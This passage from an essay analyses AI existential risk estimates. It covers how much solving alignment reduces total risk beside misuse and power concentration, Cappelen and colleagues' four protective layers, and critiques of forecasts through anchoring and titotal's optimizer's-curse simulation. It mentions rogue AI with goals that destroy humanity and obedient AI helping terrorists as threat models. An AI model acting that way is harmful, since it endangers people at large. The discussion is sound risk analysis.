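Alignment would still be the most valuable single problem to solve, but more than half of the danger would remain. The other two risks might also grow, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's argument about alignment techniques and misuse suggests. If reliably obedient AI raised the risks of misuse and power concentration by half, to 6% and 9%, the total risk would be 14.5%. Solving alignment would then have removed about 4 points instead of the 10 that the forecaster's misalignment figure suggests.

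Cappelen and colleagues describe four layers of protection, any one of which is enough for humanity to survive: science fails to produce extremely powerful AI, humanity bans it, the AI's goals stop it from destroying humanity, or people detect and disable the systems that would. Whether "solving alignment" secures the third layer depends on what the phrase means. Obedient AI is not enough, because an AI that helps a terrorist group destroy humanity when asked does not have goals that prevent the destruction. Cappelen and colleagues name misuse by terrorists and rogue AI as two of the most prominent routes to disaster, so the layer has to stop both.

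If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6%. Suppose, however, that the 50% for the third layer was only the chance that AI is obedient, and that the chance that it is obedient and also refuses to help terrorists is 30%. The third layer then fails 70% of the time, and the chance of doom is nearly 9%.

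### Whether the numbers are too uncertain for this to matter

Some critics think nobody should use these numbers at all, which would make what the numbers leave out hardly matter. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, describe the numbers as speculation that gets "laundered through pseudo-quantification". Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, because others can track who predicts AI progress accurately, and that probabilities work well alongside scenarios and other tools. That defense needs clear questions, because nobody can score a forecast without knowing which events count.

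The best evidence for the critics comes from an experiment with wording, which the blogger titotal describes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their median answers were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, the institute first mentioned some unlikely events, such as the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked people to complete "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, the latter a drop by a factor of 600,000. titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just heard.

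When describing the result, titotal compares the 1 in 20 chance of extinction from any cause with the 1 in 30 million chance of extinction caused by AI. Because these estimates differ in scope, the comparison makes the drop in extinction risk a factor of 1.5 million, when the like-for-like factor is 750,000, but this error doesn't affect the argument.

Scope matters just as little in many other cases. Leaving out misuse and power concentration makes the invented forecaster's 18.8% look like 10%, an error of less than a factor of two. Ord allowed for his estimate being off by a factor of 3 in either direction, Carlsmith's low and high inputs gave results from 0.1% to 40%, and superforecasters differ from both by more than scope can explain. Someone who wants to know whether the risk is closer to one in ten or one in a million can ignore what each estimate covers.

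Uncertainty and omission are different kinds of error. Suppose a thousand people estimate misalignment risk, and half of them guess too high and half too low. Averaging their answers may cancel much of the error. If all thousand leave out misuse, averaging only gives a more precise estimate of misalignment risk. The omission also always lowers the total, so a reader knows which way to correct it even without knowing by how much.

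Whether an estimate covers only misalignment or all AI risk matters most when the estimates being compared are within a factor of two or three of each other, as Ord's and Bengio's are, and when someone has to choose between working on alignment and working on something else.

### The June 2026 analysis

In June 2026, titotal's EA Forum post *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* made a much larger claim about uncertainty. It applies the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the highest of several uncertain estimates to be too high. For example, if a researcher estimates a threat's probability at 2% when it is really 0.25%, that threat will outrank one the researcher correctly puts at about 1%.

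The post simulates a researcher who ranks a hundred threats. Most are very improbable, with true probabilities that start at 1 in 10 million and follow a power law, so threats ten times as probable are a tenth as common. The researcher's estimate of each threat is typically wrong by a factor of up to 100 in either direction. Over thousands of runs, the researcher overestimated the top-ranked threat by a median factor of about 60,000.

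In the post, titotal treats Ord's figure for unaligned AI as his figure for all AI risk, writing that Ord "estimated that AI existential risk was 100 times that of nuclear risk". That ratio comes from Ord's estimates of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. titotal then compares it with a simulation in which half of the threats are speculative, with larger errors, and half are better understood. The top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one but was actually a quarter as dangerous. By this reasoning, Ord could estimate AI risk at 100 times nuclear risk and still consistently conclude that nuclear war was the greater danger, though titotal doesn't say that he should.

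Correcting the scope would not change this argument. On Ord's figures, the illustrative total for AI is nearly 13%, about 130 times his figure for nuclear war. An AI total more than 175 times that figure would exceed 17.5%, which is higher than his total for all existential risks.

The simulation is open to more serious objections. On its default settings, the chance that even one of the hundred threats truly has a probability of 1% or more is about 1 in 1,000. These settings almost rule out a danger as large as Ord thinks AI is, so the model can't be used to test whether he is right. One commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model rules out large threats by assumption and leaves no room for people to learn from evidence. Another argued that the choice of settings fully explained the result. In reply, titotal tried less extreme settings and still got a median overestimate of over 100 times.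 Even a 100-fold correction would reduce Ord's 10% for AI to 0.1%, the same as his figure for nuclear war.

The result also depends on how the researcher divides up the threats. A third commenter, Daniel_Friedrich, doesn't think of AI risk as a single number, and lists an AI with arbitrary goals, an AI dictatorship, and terrorism or war involving AI as separate possibilities. If the ranking has three entries for these instead of one, any of them could rank first, and the curse would affect that one most.

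If titotal is right about the size of the overestimate, scope could matter more than before. Suppose the curse had inflated the invented forecaster's misalignment figure by a factor of 50,000 and had not affected the other two. The misalignment figure would fall from 10% to 0.0002%, and the total would still be 9.8%, almost all of it from misuse and power concentration. The figures for misuse and power concentration are speculative as well and would probably need to come down too. But if they didn't, anyone who quoted the corrected misalignment figure as the total would understate the total by a factor of nearly 50,000.
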